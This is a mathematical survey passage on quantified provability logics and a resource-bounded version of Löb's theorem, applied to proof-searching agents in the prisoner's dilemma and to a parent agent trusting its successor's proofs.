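QRC1 proves φ ⊢ ψ exactly when φ → ψ is a law of PA. To prove that no law is missing, de Almeida Borges and Joosten take a ψ that doesn't follow from φ and build a finite model where φ is true and ψ is false. They only need to consider the parts of φ and ψ, with constants in place of free variables.

1. At the first point, a formula is true if and only if it follows from φ.
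2. For each true formula ◇χ, add a point above where a formula is true if and only if it follows from χ. The formulas true at the new point have fewer nested diamonds, so this process ends.
3. Use a finite set of constants as the objects. If ∀x χ(x) is false at a point, χ(c) has to be false for some constant c. Any c that doesn't occur in χ or in the formula that defines the point will do, because if χ(c) followed from that formula, so would ∀x χ(x).

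A single formula defines each point, which limits how many constants can be in use there. The same finite set is therefore large enough for every point.

This construction wouldn't work in a language with "or", because A ∨ B can follow from φ when neither A nor B does. Step 1 would then make A ∨ B true and both A and B false.

The last step is to turn the model into a realization. Solovay's method provides a sentence for each point. In the three-point example, let λs and λt be the sentences for s and t, and let P(y) mean

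(λs and y is even) or (λt and y is odd).

In a model with m objects, the remainder when y is divided by m determines which object y represents, so a quantifier over all numbers reduces to m cases. PA refutes neither λs nor λt, so it doesn't refute P(n) for any number n. But PA proves that λs and λt aren't both true, so it refutes ∀y P(y).

A program can decide which strictly positive implications are laws, because every unprovable implication fails in a finite model. The models can be large, and the known upper bound on the memory required is super-exponential. A program can decide the strictly positive fragment of GL in polynomial time, according to *Strictly Positive Fragments of the Provability Logic of Heyting Arithmetic*.

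The strictly positive laws are also more stable than the full set. They are the same for every theory that extends IΣ1, has a computable list of axioms and proves only truths, regardless of how we describe the axioms.

The strictly positive laws stay the same if we replace PA with Heyting arithmetic (HA), which has the same axioms but uses constructive logic, in which "A or not A" is not a general law. Even with quantifiers, these laws are exactly the theorems of QRC1. Finding the propositional provability logic of HA was an open problem for about fifty years, and the logic Mojtaba Mojtahedi recently found is decidable but complicated.

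The proof for HA uses the same realizations as before. These turn strictly positive formulas into combinations of Σ1 and Π1 statements, and HA proves that such a combination is refutable in HA if and only if it is refutable in PA. A diamond therefore has the same effect in both theories. If PA doesn't prove one of the resulting implications, HA doesn't either, because every theorem of HA is a theorem of PA.

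### Payoffs that PA does not rule out

In QRC1's language, we can write ◇P(u) for "PA doesn't rule out a payoff of u". We can also write ◇C ∧ ◇D to say that the chicken rule never applies, where C and D stand for "the agent cooperates" and "the agent defects". QRC1 derives ◇⊤ from this formula, so if PA refutes neither action, PA is consistent.

But we can't write "PA proves that the payoff is u" in this language. If we add a letter N(u) for "the payoff is not u", we can write ◇N(u), which means that PA doesn't prove that the payoff is u. This helps only a little, because the agents in earlier sections act when they find a proof, and we can still express only that there is no proof.

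De Almeida Borges and Joosten also give a second reading of the formulas, in which P(x) stands for a set of axioms that can vary with x. ∀x P(x) combines all these sets into one theory, and ◇ expresses consistency. Under this reading, ◇∀x P(x) ⊢ ∀x ◇P(x) means that if the combined theory is consistent, so is each theory in it. The converse fails because two consistent theories can contradict each other. QRC1 is complete for this reading too. The reading might suit an agent with infinitely many possible successors that all use different theories.

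### A box that binds every variable

Rostislav Yavorsky kept all the connectives and quantifiers but changed the meaning of the box. In his logic QGLb, □P(u) means that PA proves ∀u P(u). In *An Arithmetically Complete Predicate Modal Logic* (2021), Hao and Tourlakis call such a box "opaque", because a quantifier outside it can't bind a variable inside. They call the usual box "transparent".

The characteristic axiom of QGLb is

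□A → □∀x A.

It reflects the fact that anyone who has proved A for an unspecified x has also proved ∀x A. The Barcan formula becomes trivial, because ∀x □φ(x) now means the same as □∀x φ(x). PA is no stronger, but the language can no longer express the difference between separate proofs of each instance and one general proof.

Yavorsky proved that QGLb is arithmetically complete. Hao and Tourlakis proved the same for the closely related logic ML3, whose box also represents proofs in ordinary predicate logic. They work with a consistent theory that adds finitely many axioms to PA.

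This difference matters because of Montagna's law ◇[NGB] → ◇◇⊤. No variable is free under its boxes, so it means the same with an opaque box and is still a law of PA. But it fails in a two-point model, so QGLb doesn't prove it. It also stops being a law if we add to PA the axiom that NGB is consistent. The new theory can define a model of NGB, which gives a realization that makes [NGB] provable, and the law then fails for the same reason as in Montagna's example with ZF.

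The theorems of QGLb are therefore the laws that hold for every such extension, not all the laws of PA. A program can list these theorems but can't decide whether an arbitrary formula is one, because the formulas without boxes are those of ordinary predicate logic, which is undecidable.

For agents, the main loss is that the language cannot express "there is a u such that PA proves that the payoff is u". With an opaque box, □P(u) means that PA proves that *every* number is the payoff, so a quantifier in front of it has nothing to bind. The language can express Nisan's clause with the quantifiers inside the box, but that version makes the agent cooperate whatever the payoffs are. If the list of payoffs is finite, the problem does not arise, because each payoff can have its own letter, as in GL.

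Statements about a single general proof also fit, including the policy of committing only when one proof covers every circumstance.

The opposite restriction is to allow quantifiers only outside boxes. This keeps ∃u □P(u) and excludes □∃u P(u). *Predicate provability logic with non-modalized quantifiers* considers this language. Its laws are still Π2-complete for PA, which is not surprising because the language includes the formula about Sum from the start of this section. The laws match the theorems of QGL for a theory that can settle whether QGL proves each formula in the language, but no consistent theory with a computable list of axioms can do this.

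### What finite models can settle

In the full language, QGL and finite models still provide a partial test. A formula is a law if QGL proves it, and it isn't a law if it fails in a finite model on a suitable frame.

To prove the second half, Artemov and Dzhaparidze had to handle domains that grow from one point to the next, so they couldn't assign objects by remainders. Their solution, as Kogure and Kurahashi outline it, uses a Σ1 formula θk(x) for each object k, meaning "the number x represents k". No number represents two objects. If the Solovay sentence for a point is true, every number represents an object in that point's domain, and every object in the domain has a number that represents it.

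The earlier two-point countermodel to the Barcan formula, where a second object exists only at the upper point, illustrates this. In the resulting realization, every number in fact represents the first object. PA can prove this for each number separately, because θk(x) is a Σ1 formula. But the Solovay sentence for the upper point implies that some number represents the second object, and PA can't refute that sentence, so it can't prove that all numbers represent the first.

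The test doesn't settle formulas that QGL doesn't prove but that hold in every finite model. Montagna's law about NGB is one. Another is the formula "if < is a strict ordering, then some object has nothing above it", which isn't a law because it is false of the natural numbers. If < ranks payoffs, this formula means that some payoff has none higher. Finite models therefore can't show that payoffs might have no upper limit, a possibility that was one of the reasons for introducing quantifiers.

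There is no such gap for one-variable formulas or strictly positive implications. In the full language, no program can close the gap, because the set of laws is Π2-complete, so neither the laws nor the formulas that aren't laws can be listed.

Allowing infinite models doesn't make the laws listable either. *Predicate counterparts of modal logics of provability* proves that the set of formulas valid on every frame for QGL is Π¹₁-hard, and so outside the arithmetical hierarchy, even for formulas with very few variables and one-place letters. Being valid on all these frames also doesn't guarantee that a formula is a law.

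### Finite models for other provability predicates

Besides their result about Σ2 descriptions of the axioms, Kogure and Kurahashi prove a theorem about models with finitely many points that all have the same finite domain. "Above" can be any relation between the points, so a point can even be above itself. If a formula fails in such a model, there is a Σ1 provability predicate under which PA doesn't prove some realization of the formula.

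Their predicate lists the theorems of PA in the usual way unless a certain computation changes its value, which can happen only if PA is inconsistent. If the value changed, the predicate would then list formulas chosen to imitate the model. Since PA is consistent, the value never changes and the predicate applies to exactly the theorems of PA, but PA can't prove that the value never changes.

These predicates satisfy the distribution axiom but can lack other familiar properties. For instance, the Löb axiom fails in a model with a single point that is above itself and at which p is false. So for some of these predicates, PA doesn't prove every instance of the Löb axiom. The agents in earlier sections rely on the standard predicate, and the same arguments might not work with another predicate that is true of the same sentences.

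Any one-variable formula that holds under all these predicates follows from predicate logic, the distribution axiom and the Barcan formula, together with the usual rules. Kogure and Kurahashi leave open whether their earlier theorem about Σ2 descriptions also holds for finite models with endless ascending paths, for example around a loop.

### Which payoff statements fit

The table below is an inference from the definitions of the languages, not a result from the works discussed here. P(u) means "the payoff is u", and P(u, v) means "the payoff in circumstance u is v". The last column is for comparison, since no program can list the laws of that language.

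| Statement | One variable | QRC1 | Yavorsky's logic | Quantifiers only outside boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA proves that the payoff is 10 (with its own letter) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| PA rules out no payoff: ∀u ◇P(u) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| PA proves some particular payoff: ∃u □P(u) | yes | no | no | yes |
| PA proves that there is a payoff: □∃u P(u) | yes | no | yes | no |
| Mennen's rule with one threshold | yes | no | no | yes |
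| Nisan's comparison of two provable payoffs | no | no | no | yes |
| Each circumstance has a provable payoff: ∀u∃v □P(u, v) | no | no | no | yes |
| One proof covers every circumstance: □∀u∃v P(u, v) | no | no | yes | no |

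## Quantifying over proofs and over sentences

The languages discussed so far quantify over numbers, such as payoffs. An agent that wants to rely on its future proofs might prefer to quantify over proofs, or over the sentences it could prove. An agent using PA can already rely on proofs to a limited extent, because for each number n, PA proves "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". The logic of proofs takes this principle as an axiom.

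### Giving each proof a name

In 1933, Kurt Gödel proposed reading □ as "it is provable that" in the modal logic S4. This logic has the axiom □φ → φ, which GL leaves out, and the rule that lets us infer □A from A. Together these would make PA prove its own consistency, so □ can't mean provability in PA. *On Two Models of Provability* (Artemov, 2007) recounts that Gödel suggested fixing this in a 1938 lecture by replacing "φ is provable" with "t is a proof of φ". The lecture wasn't published until 1995, after Sergei Artemov had independently developed the logic of proofs, LP.

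In LP, t:φ means that t is a proof of φ. The simplest terms are proof variables, which stand for arbitrary proofs, and constants, which stand for proofs of axioms. Three operations combine them:

- If t proves φ → ψ and s proves φ, then t·s proves ψ.
- t + s proves everything that t proves and everything that s proves.
- If t proves φ, then !t proves t:φ.

LP's axioms are the propositional tautologies, the facts about these operations, and t:φ → φ.

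Artemov gives an example that suits an agent with two searches running. Suppose it will find either a proof x of A or a proof y of B, but doesn't know which. It can already name a proof of "x proves A, or B is true":

1. Let a be a proof of x:A → (x:A ∨ B). If x proves A, then !x proves x:A, so a·!x proves x:A ∨ B.
2. Let b be a proof of B → (x:A ∨ B). If y proves B, then b·y proves x:A ∨ B.
3. The term a·!x + b·y therefore works in both cases.

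Replacing each term with a box gives the S4 theorem □A ∨ □B → □(□A ∨ B). Artemov proved that every theorem of S4 comes from a theorem of LP in this way.

A realization now also assigns a number to each proof variable and constant, and t:φ means that the number for t codes a PA proof with φ as one of its lines. LP is decidable, and it proves exactly the laws if the constants stand for proofs of the right axioms. Its laws are also exactly the formulas that are true under every realization, whereas in GL □p → p is true under every realization but is not a law.

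The difference between t:φ → φ and □φ → φ is that □φ means only that some number codes a proof of φ. PA can decide whether a particular number codes such a proof, but □φ alone doesn't specify a number. In a nonstandard model of PA, the number that makes □φ true may be infinite, in which case it doesn't code a real proof.

The LP theorem p:φ → φ, where p is a proof variable, means that PA proves the implication separately for each value of p, not that PA proves a single statement about all proofs. LP therefore lets a parent agent trust any proof that it can name in advance. If its successor is better at finding proofs, the parent usually can't name in advance the proofs the successor will find.

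### Quantifiers over proofs

With a quantifier over proofs, the parent can write

∀u (u:φ → φ).

As in Montagna's counterexample to the Barcan formula, the statement "for every x, if x is a proof of φ, then φ" is equivalent to □φ → φ, so the Löbian obstacle returns when a single statement covers all proofs.

Rostislav Yavorsky (also spelled Yavorskii) studied languages with quantifiers over proofs. Yavorsky (2001), in *Provability logics with quantifiers on proofs*, points out that they extend GL, because □A becomes "there is a proof u of A". Yavorskii (2003), in *On Prenex Fragment of Provability Logic with Quantifiers on Proofs*, considers only formulas with no quantifier inside a proof claim. The formulas true under every interpretation are then those valid in a class of Kripke-style models, and the set of them is decidable if the interpretations are injective. But this fragment can't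 express □(□φ → φ), because the inner box is a quantifier over proofs, so an agent using it couldn't state Löb's theorem.

*On Kripke-style Semantics for the Provability Logic of Gödel's Proof Predicate* (Yavorskiy, 2005) gives models for the language without this restriction. Whether a formula is valid in these models is decidable, but the paper leaves open whether the valid formulas are all the formulas that hold in arithmetic. These languages have letters only for complete sentences, so they still need a separate letter for each payoff.

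### Payoffs and proofs in the same language

To write "t proves that the payoff is u" for a variable payoff u, we need predicate letters and quantifiers over numbers as well. Artemov and Yavorskaya (2001) proved in *On first order logic of proofs* that the resulting logic is not recursively axiomatizable. So naming proofs doesn't remove the limit that Vardanyan found for □.

One way to see why uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950: no program can list exactly the sentences of predicate logic that are true in every finite structure.

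Variables in a proof claim work as they do under the box, so p:R(x, y) is true of two numbers when a line of p is R with their numerals in place of x and y. A proof has finitely many lines, so p:R(x, y) is true of only finitely many pairs. We can make it true of exactly the pairs in any given finite set, for example by letting R(x, y) be "x = x and y = y" and choosing a proof p that derives this for only those pairs.

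Now take a sentence σ of predicate logic whose only letter is R. Let σ′ be the result of replacing R(x, y) with p:R(x, y) and restricting every quantifier to numbers x for which q:D(x) is true. Consider the formula

∃x q:D(x) → σ′.

1. Suppose σ is true in every finite structure. Under any realization, the numbers that satisfy q:D(x) form a finite structure, unless there are none. So the formula is true. PA can verify this by going through the lines of p and q, so the formula is a law.
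2. Suppose σ is false in some finite structure. We can choose p and q to reproduce that structure. The formula is then false under this realization, so it isn't a law.

A list of all the laws would therefore give us a list of all the sentences true in every finite structure, which Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out.

For example, let σ be "if R is a strict ordering, then some object has nothing above it". As noted earlier, σ isn't a law, although it holds in every finite structure, but the version with proof terms is a law. When a single proof ranks payoffs, one of them is the highest, even if payoffs in general have no upper limit. Because each proof is finite, the agent's situation is simpler, but the general laws are impossible to list.

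### A first-order system that settles for less

Artemov and Tatiana Yavorskaya later developed FOLP, a first-order logic of proofs whose theorems all hold under a natural provability interpretation. FOLP isn't meant to prove every law, but it proves enough to match first-order S4, just as LP matches propositional S4. Yavorskaya (2012) notes in the talk *First order logic of proofs* that how to read first-order S4 in terms of provability was an open question until 2011.

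FOLP attaches a set of variables X to each proof claim. Yavorskaya and Popova (2025), in *On Semantics of First-Order Justification Logic with Binding Modalities*, explain the notation with two readings of "t proves P(x)":

- In t:∅ P(x), the set is empty. The claim is that t proves the formula P(x) with x left as a free variable. No quantifier outside the claim can bind x.
- In t:x P(x), the set contains x. The claim is that t proves P(x) for a particular value of x, and a quantifier outside can bind x.

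The first claim implies the second. It also implies that the term genx(t), which represents the proof t with a generalization step added, proves ∀x P(x). The second claim does not imply this, because a proof for one value need not work for others. FOLP can therefore express both the separate proofs and the single general proof, which the Barcan formula would conflate. Yavorsky's logic with the opaque box could express only the general proof.

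FOLP has completeness theorems for abstract models, but not for arithmetic. *Possible world semantics for first-order logic of proofs* (2014) gives one kind of model, and *Tableaux for First Order Logic of Proofs* (Ghari, 2016) presents a proof-search system that is complete for another.

Yavorskaya and Popova add boxes with the same sets of variables and prove completeness for the combined system. Their axioms include □Xφ → φ, and their rules let us put a box in front of any theorem. As in S4, this box can't mean provability in PA, so an agent that used the system to reason about its own PA proofs would start from a false principle.

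### "Whatever my successor proves is true"

A parent might want to trust its successor about every sentence, whatever proof the successor finds. With a quantifier over sentences, this becomes

∀p (□p → p).

Artemov and Beklemishev (1993), in *On Propositional Quantifiers in Provability Logic*, point out that there is no natural way to express ∀p(□p → p) as a single sentence of arithmetic. A quantifier over sentences is a quantifier over their codes, so the last p, which is outside the box, has to mean "the sentence with code p is true". By Tarski's theorem, no arithmetical formula means this for all sentences, so it is unclear what □∀p(□p → p) would mean. The earlier theory T1 avoids the problem by expressing trust in T0 with a separate axiom for each formula.

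Arithmetic can define truth for sentences up to any fixed complexity. If the successor proves only such sentences, the parent can state in a single sentence that whatever the successor proves is true. But PA can't prove that sentence, because it implies that PA is consistent.

Statements in which every p is inside a box cause no such difficulty, because PA can express provability for all sentences at once. The table compares three forms of trust.

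| Form of trust | Status |
|---|---|
| For all n and p, PA proves "if n codes a proof of p, then p" | PA proves this |
| For all p, PA proves □p → p | equivalent to the inconsistency of PA |
| PA proves "for all p, if PA proves p, then p" | not expressible as one arithmetical sentence |

The second row follows from applying Löb's theorem to ⊥. *On Shavrukov's Non-Isomorphism Theorem for Diagonalizable Algebras* (Kolmakov, 2022) calls the kind of trust in the first row "small reflection" and notes that a theory much weaker than PA proves it for each formula.

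Quantifiers over sentences can still express useful facts. Artemov and Beklemishev mention Goldfarb's principle, that for any p and q there is an r for which PA proves

(□p ∨ □q) ↔ □r.

So an agent that acts if it finds a proof of either p or q could search for a proof of the single sentence r instead.

### The algebra of provability

Artemov and Beklemishev avoid the difficulty with truth by studying statements in which every sentence variable is inside a box and every quantifier is outside the boxes. These statements describe the provability algebra of PA, also called its diagonalizable algebra or Magari algebra. Its elements are arithmetical sentences, and two sentences count as the same element if PA proves them equivalent. Its operations are the connectives and □. The first-order theory of this algebra is the set of all true statements about it that use only equations, connectives and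 quantifiers over its elements.

Solovay's work implies that a program can decide any statement with only universal quantifiers in front, such as "for all p and q, PA proves □(p ∧ q) → □p". The question is whether a program can also decide statements in which "for all" and "there is" alternate, as they do in Goldfarb's principle.

Artemov and Beklemishev first restrict the quantifiers to sentences built from ⊥ with connectives and boxes. These are the formulas without letters that describe what the simplest agents do. The theory of this smaller algebra is decidable:

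1. In the chain of levels used earlier, each such sentence is true either at finitely many levels or at all but finitely many.
2. Every set of levels of this kind belongs to some sentence, and PA proves two sentences equivalent exactly when they have the same set.
3. Boxes depend only on the order of the levels, so statements about all these sentences become statements about finite sets of numbers and the order of the numbers.
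4. Richard Büchi had found a procedure that decides all such statements.

The procedure is impractically slow in general, because no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the time a program needs. But an agent with a fixed list of actions and payoffs could in principle settle any question of the form "for every sentence of this kind, is there another that PA proves to be related to it in this way?"

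This decidability is fragile. Artemov and Beklemishev allow one additional letter b, which can stand for any arithmetical sentence, while the quantifiers still range only over sentences built from ⊥. No program can decide which formulas are then true for every b. The proof encodes finite partial orderings, such as a family tree ordered by descent. Let Ci be a sentence that is true only at level i. For any finite partial ordering, Solovay's method provides a sentence b such that PA proves

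(b ∧ Ci) → ◇(b ∧ Cj)

exactly when i comes before j in the ordering. The quantifiers can then range over the members of the ordering. Logicians already knew that no program can decide which statements are true of all finite partial orderings.

The same method answers a question from Solomon Feferman about sequences such as PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on, continued past the finite stages. If we have a box for each theory in the sequence and can quantify over the theories, no algorithm can decide which formulas are true whatever the sentence letters stand for, even when no quantifier is inside a box. This affects a designer who asks general questions like "is there a theory in this sequence that proves enough for the agent to succeed?"

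In 1993 it was still unknown whether the theory of PA's full algebra was decidable. Shavrukov (1997) proved in *Undecidability in diagonalizable algebras* that it is undecidable, for PA and a wide class of other theories. The theory of an algebra contains either each statement or its negation, so a program that could list the theory could also decide it. Shavrukov's result therefore implies that no program can list a complete set of axioms for the theory.

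| Quantifiers range over | Theory |
|---|---|
| sentences built from ⊥ | decidable, but very slowly |
| sentences built from ⊥, with one letter for an arbitrary sentence | undecidable |
| GL formulas with n letters, where n is at least 1 and formulas that GL proves equivalent count as one | undecidable |
| all arithmetical sentences | undecidable and outside the arithmetical hierarchy |

Artemov and Beklemishev proved the first three results. The fourth is Shavrukov's, and Artemov states it more precisely as the mutual interpretability of this theory and the set of true arithmetical sentences. A program with an oracle for arithmetical truth could therefore decide the theory. Boolos and McGee proved that the same oracle isn't enough to decide which quantified modal formulas are always true. By this measure, quantifying over sentences is slightly less complicated than using predicate letters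 for payoffs, but still far too complicated for an agent with a halting oracle to decide.

According to Kolmakov, Shavrukov's undecidability result already holds for statements with four alternating blocks of quantifiers ("for all … there are … for all … there are …"). Kolmakov also reports that the algebras of PA and the set theory ZF have the same structure if we leave out □, but that with □, some first-order statement is true of one and false of the other. As with the laws of quantified provability, an agent that switches from PA to ZF can't assume that all the general principles stay the same.

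Removing most of the connectives doesn't always make a theory decidable. Pakhomov, in *Undecidability of the elementary theory of the semilattice of GLP-words*, considers sentences built from ⊤ with "and" and a series of consistency operators. The nth operator means that the sentence it applies to is consistent with PA and all true Πn sentences, which have n alternating blocks of quantifiers starting with "for all". The theory of these sentences is undecidable, but it becomes decidable with only the operators for n = 0 and n = 1. The first is the ordinary diamond, and the second corresponds to the predictor suggested earlier that knows every true sentence of the form "every number has property P".

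## Agents that search proofs only up to a variable length

An agent with an unlimited proof search needs a halting oracle. A real program has to stop, so it might consider only proofs of at most k characters. We write □≤k φ for "some PA proof of φ has at most k characters". Only finitely many strings are that short, so a program can check them all, and PA always proves or refutes □≤k φ.

The limit on proof length can change what an agent does. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) considers CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Against DefectBot, CupodBot cooperates if its limit is 10 characters, because the proof is longer than that, but it finds the proof and defects if its limit is a billion.

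Most results about such agents hold for every sufficiently large limit k on proof length. To state them, we need to quantify over k, which then appears as a variable under the box.

### Joining finitely many proofs

The Barcan formula fails because infinitely many separate proofs may not combine into one. Finitely many proofs always do. For any formula φ(x), PA proves

∀t (∀x<t □φ(x) → □∀x<t φ(x)).

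The proof is by induction on t:

1. If t is 0, there are no numbers below t, so PA trivially proves "φ(x) for all x below 0".
2. Suppose the implication holds for t, and PA proves φ(x) for each x below t + 1. Then PA proves "φ(x) for all x below t", and it also proves φ(t).
3. PA proves that every number below t + 1 is either below t or equal to t. With this fact, it can join the two proofs into a proof of "φ(x) for all x below t + 1".

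This doesn't bring back the Barcan formula, because each joined proof covers only the numbers below some t.

The joined proof gets longer as t grows. Suppose φ(x) means "action x yields at most 10", each φ(x) has a proof of 1,000 characters, and adding that proof to the joined proof takes another 50 characters.

| Number of actions | Length of joined proof | Fits a limit of 10,000? |
|---|---|---|
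| 1 | 1,050 | yes |
| 9 | 9,450 | yes |
| 10 | 10,500 | no |
| 1,000 | 1,050,000 | no |

An agent with this limit can prove the claim for any one of the thousand actions, but joining the proofs for even ten of them exceeds the limit. The agent could still succeed if a shorter general argument exists, for example because the universe's program caps every payoff at 10.

With infinitely many actions, a fixed limit isn't enough even for the separate claims. Only finitely many sentences have proofs of at most k characters, and φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all different sentences, so the limit would have to grow with x.

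Failed searches have the same problem with proof length. The direct proof that a search fails contains a separate check of every string of at most k characters, so its length grows exponentially with k.

### Löb's theorem with a limit on length

For any particular k and any sentence φ, PA proves □≤k φ → φ. If φ has a proof of length at most k, PA proves φ, and otherwise PA proves that there is no such proof. Löb's theorem therefore can't hold with □≤k in place of □ for a fixed k, because PA would then prove every sentence.

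Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem*, avoids this by requiring one proof that covers every large k. Critch and colleagues state a special case, which is enough for their agents. Let p(k) be a formula with k as its only free variable, and let f be an increasing computable function that satisfies the growth condition f(k) ≻ O(lg k), where lg is the logarithm to base 2. Suppose that for some number k1, the proof system proves

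(∀k > k1)(□≤f(k) p(k) → p(k)).

Then there is a number k2 such that the system proves

(∀k > k2) p(k).

The proof system can be PA or an extension of it. The theorem assumes that the system can write a number k in about lg k characters, as binary notation does, because k copies of s followed by 0 would take too much room. It also assumes that the system can verify any proof of n characters in at most e × n characters, for some constant e. The general theorem allows longer verifications, but f must then grow faster.

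Critch and colleagues define the growth condition to mean that, for *some* positive constant c, f(k) is greater than c × lg k whenever k is large, which is too weak. Let p(k) be the false statement k ≠ k. Any proof of it has to include the digits of k, so if c is small, no proof fits within c × lg k characters. The system can prove this, so the theorem's assumption is true but its conclusion is false. The condition has to hold for *every* positive constant c. The paper's functions, k and k/2, satisfy this stronger condition.

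### How the proof keeps track of lengths

The argument follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem, with a second limit g(k) that is a small fixed fraction of f(k). "Large k" means every k above some fixed number.

1. A version of the diagonal lemma with a variable gives a formula B(k) such that the system proves, for all k, B(k) ↔ (□≤g(k) B(k) → p(k)).
2. Suppose B(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. The system can verify that proof in e × g(k) characters. Combining the proof, its verification and the equivalence in step 1 gives a proof of p(k). For large k, it fits within f(k) characters.
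3. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) then follows. The system has now proved □≤g(k) B(k) → p(k) for all large k.
4. By step 1, the system proves B(k) for all large k.
5. The proof in step 4 is a single proof with a fixed length, say N. To get B(k) for a particular k, we only have to add that number, which costs a multiple of lg k characters. For large k, the result fits within g(k). The system can verify this too, so it proves □≤g(k) B(k) for all large k.
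6. By step 3, it proves p(k) for all large k.

Step 5 depends on having a single proof for all k. If B(k) needed a separate proof for each k, those proofs might grow faster than g(k) and never fit within that length.

In steps 2 and 5, the system itself must prove that f(k) and g(k) are eventually large enough, but the growth condition requires only that this is true. The proof is easy for functions like k and k/2. In a list of open problems, Levine mentions that Critch's theorem requires "internal domination", which seems to refer to this need for a proof within the system.

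Duclaux and colleagues prove the theorem with f(k) = k for a specific proof system and check it in Lean. They prove that the work needed to verify a proof is at most polynomial in its length, rather than assuming that it is proportional to the length. A polynomial bound is enough here because g(k) can be a small root of k.

### Bounded agents that cooperate

DupocBot works like FairBot but searches only proofs of up to k characters. When it plays a copy of itself, there seems to be an infinite regress, since each program has to prove that the other finds a proof about it. Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen, and around 95% guessed that the search would fail and both programs would defect.

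Two copies of DupocBot cooperate once k is large enough. Let p(k) be the statement "DupocBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, DupocBot finds it and cooperates. The system can prove this for all k at once, so the theorem applies with f(k) = k and k1 = 0. Two copies of CupodBot defect by the same argument with the actions swapped, although CupodBot looks friendlier than DupocBot.

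The function f(k) has to be smaller than k for some agents, such as CIMCIC, which cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". A proof that two copies of CIMCIC both cooperate can be extended to a proof of this conditional by adding c characters. If the original proof has at most k/2 characters and k is at least 2c, the extended proof has at most k characters. The theorem therefore applies with f(k) = k/2, and the two copies cooperate. CIMCIC and DupocBot also cooperate with each other.

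The two players can cooperate even if their limits differ. Suppose one DupocBot has limit m and its opponent has limit n. The opponent's program contains the number n, so any sentence about that program gets longer as n grows. Critch's post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* describes a version that adds a small allowance for the size of its input. With this allowance, the two programs cooperate whenever m and n are both above some threshold.

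In an earlier version of the paper on the theorem, Critch (2016) contrasts this kind of cooperation with that of older programs that cooperate only if the opponent's code is identical to their own. DupocBot cooperates with a much broader class of opponents, roughly those that always cooperate with an agent whose cooperation is easy to prove.

None of these results gives an actual threshold. Levine asks for an explicit k above which two bounded FairBots cooperate in some standard system. A related question is how much longer the proof of φ can be than the proof of □φ → φ in Löb's theorem. With an answer, a designer would know how large a limit to choose.

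Another obstacle is that checking every string takes exponential time. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs happened to try the right proof first, they would cooperate almost immediately. The difficulty is then to find a good search order, which is probably the right problem to work on, since theorem provers already use heuristics for it.

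### What still lacks a bounded version

In a note added to their paper on modal agents in 2021, Barasz and colleagues wrote that bounded versions of its results "have yet to be proved". These versions don't follow directly from GL, because each box needs its own limit on proof length. If A → B has a proof of a characters and A has one of b characters, then B has a proof of about a + b characters. Some theorems of GL become false. For example, □¬□A → □⊥ fails if the inner box has a limit, because PA can prove that a limited search finds nothing.

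Critch and colleagues list ten open problems. The table includes the progress that Duclaux and colleagues report. DIMCID is an agent that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects".

| Problem | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Prove Löb's theorem with a proof that refers to itself, without a fixed-point sentence | open, but Payor's lemma gives cooperation without such a sentence |
| 2. Find when a population with DupocBots evolves to reward provable cooperation | simulations only |
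| 3. DupocBot against CupodBot | solved: DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates |
| 4. Run two DupocBots on an ordinary computer | open |
| 5. CupodBot against CIMCIC | reduced to questions about proof length |
| 6. DupocBot against DIMCID | solved: both defect |
| 7. Find a version of GL that tracks proof lengths | open |
| 8. Extend the Haskell program for modal agents to compute the limits they need | open |
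| 9. Build a bounded PrudentBot | solved |
| 10. Build an agent for a game with three actions that tries for mutual cooperation, then for mutual defection | open |

On the first problem, *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* uses Payor's lemma to show that a group of agents cooperates. The proof takes about 6 lines, compared with about 18 for one that includes a proof of Löb's theorem. The post deals with unlimited proof searches, but shorter proofs should also help agents that search only up to a limited length.

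Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs in which the more successful ones become more common. Every population ended in full cooperation. DupocBot was sometimes the only survivor, but it usually shared the population with CooperateBot and a program that cooperates with whoever cooperates with CooperateBot.

The sixth problem turned up an error. Critch and colleagues had said, as an easy exercise, that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues prove that for any opponent, DIMCID defects once its limit is large enough:

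1. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects.
2. "If DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" then has a slightly longer proof, because its "if" part is false.
3. DIMCID finds that proof and defects.
4. A short proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, it defects.

DupocBot can't prove that DIMCID cooperates, since this is false, so it defects as well.

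### Proving that a search fails

In several of these games, the remaining difficulty is that a proof that another program's search fails may be longer than the search's own limit. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that it defects. The program cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so it finds none and defects. "This program defects" is therefore true but has no proof of at most k characters. A proof that the search fails can be turned into a proof of this sentence by adding a few lines, so the first proof can't be much shorter than k characters.

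This affects the bounded PrudentBot, whose second search is for a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Against a copy of itself or DupocBot, this proof has to show that a search with limit k fails. Both players cooperate if the proof fits within k characters and defect otherwise. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if it fits, the system can also prove, in about n characters, that no proof of at most n characters leads to a contradiction. They know of no result that settles whether this is possible. The same question about consistency is also an obstacle to solving the fifth problem.

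One can avoid the question by giving PrudentBot a larger limit for its second search. Suppose this limit grows exponentially with k, fast enough to fit a check of every string of at most k characters. When PrudentBot plays a copy of itself, the second search looks for a proof that the copy defects against DefectBot. PA can prove that this search succeeds for all large k:

1. Against DefectBot, the copy first looks for a proof of at most k characters that DefectBot cooperates.
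2. If there is no such proof, checking every string proves that the search fails, and so that the copy defects. This proof fits within the larger limit.
3. If there is such a proof, PA is inconsistent, because it also proves that DefectBot defects. PA then has a proof of every sentence, and a proof that the copy defects against DefectBot fits easily within the larger limit.

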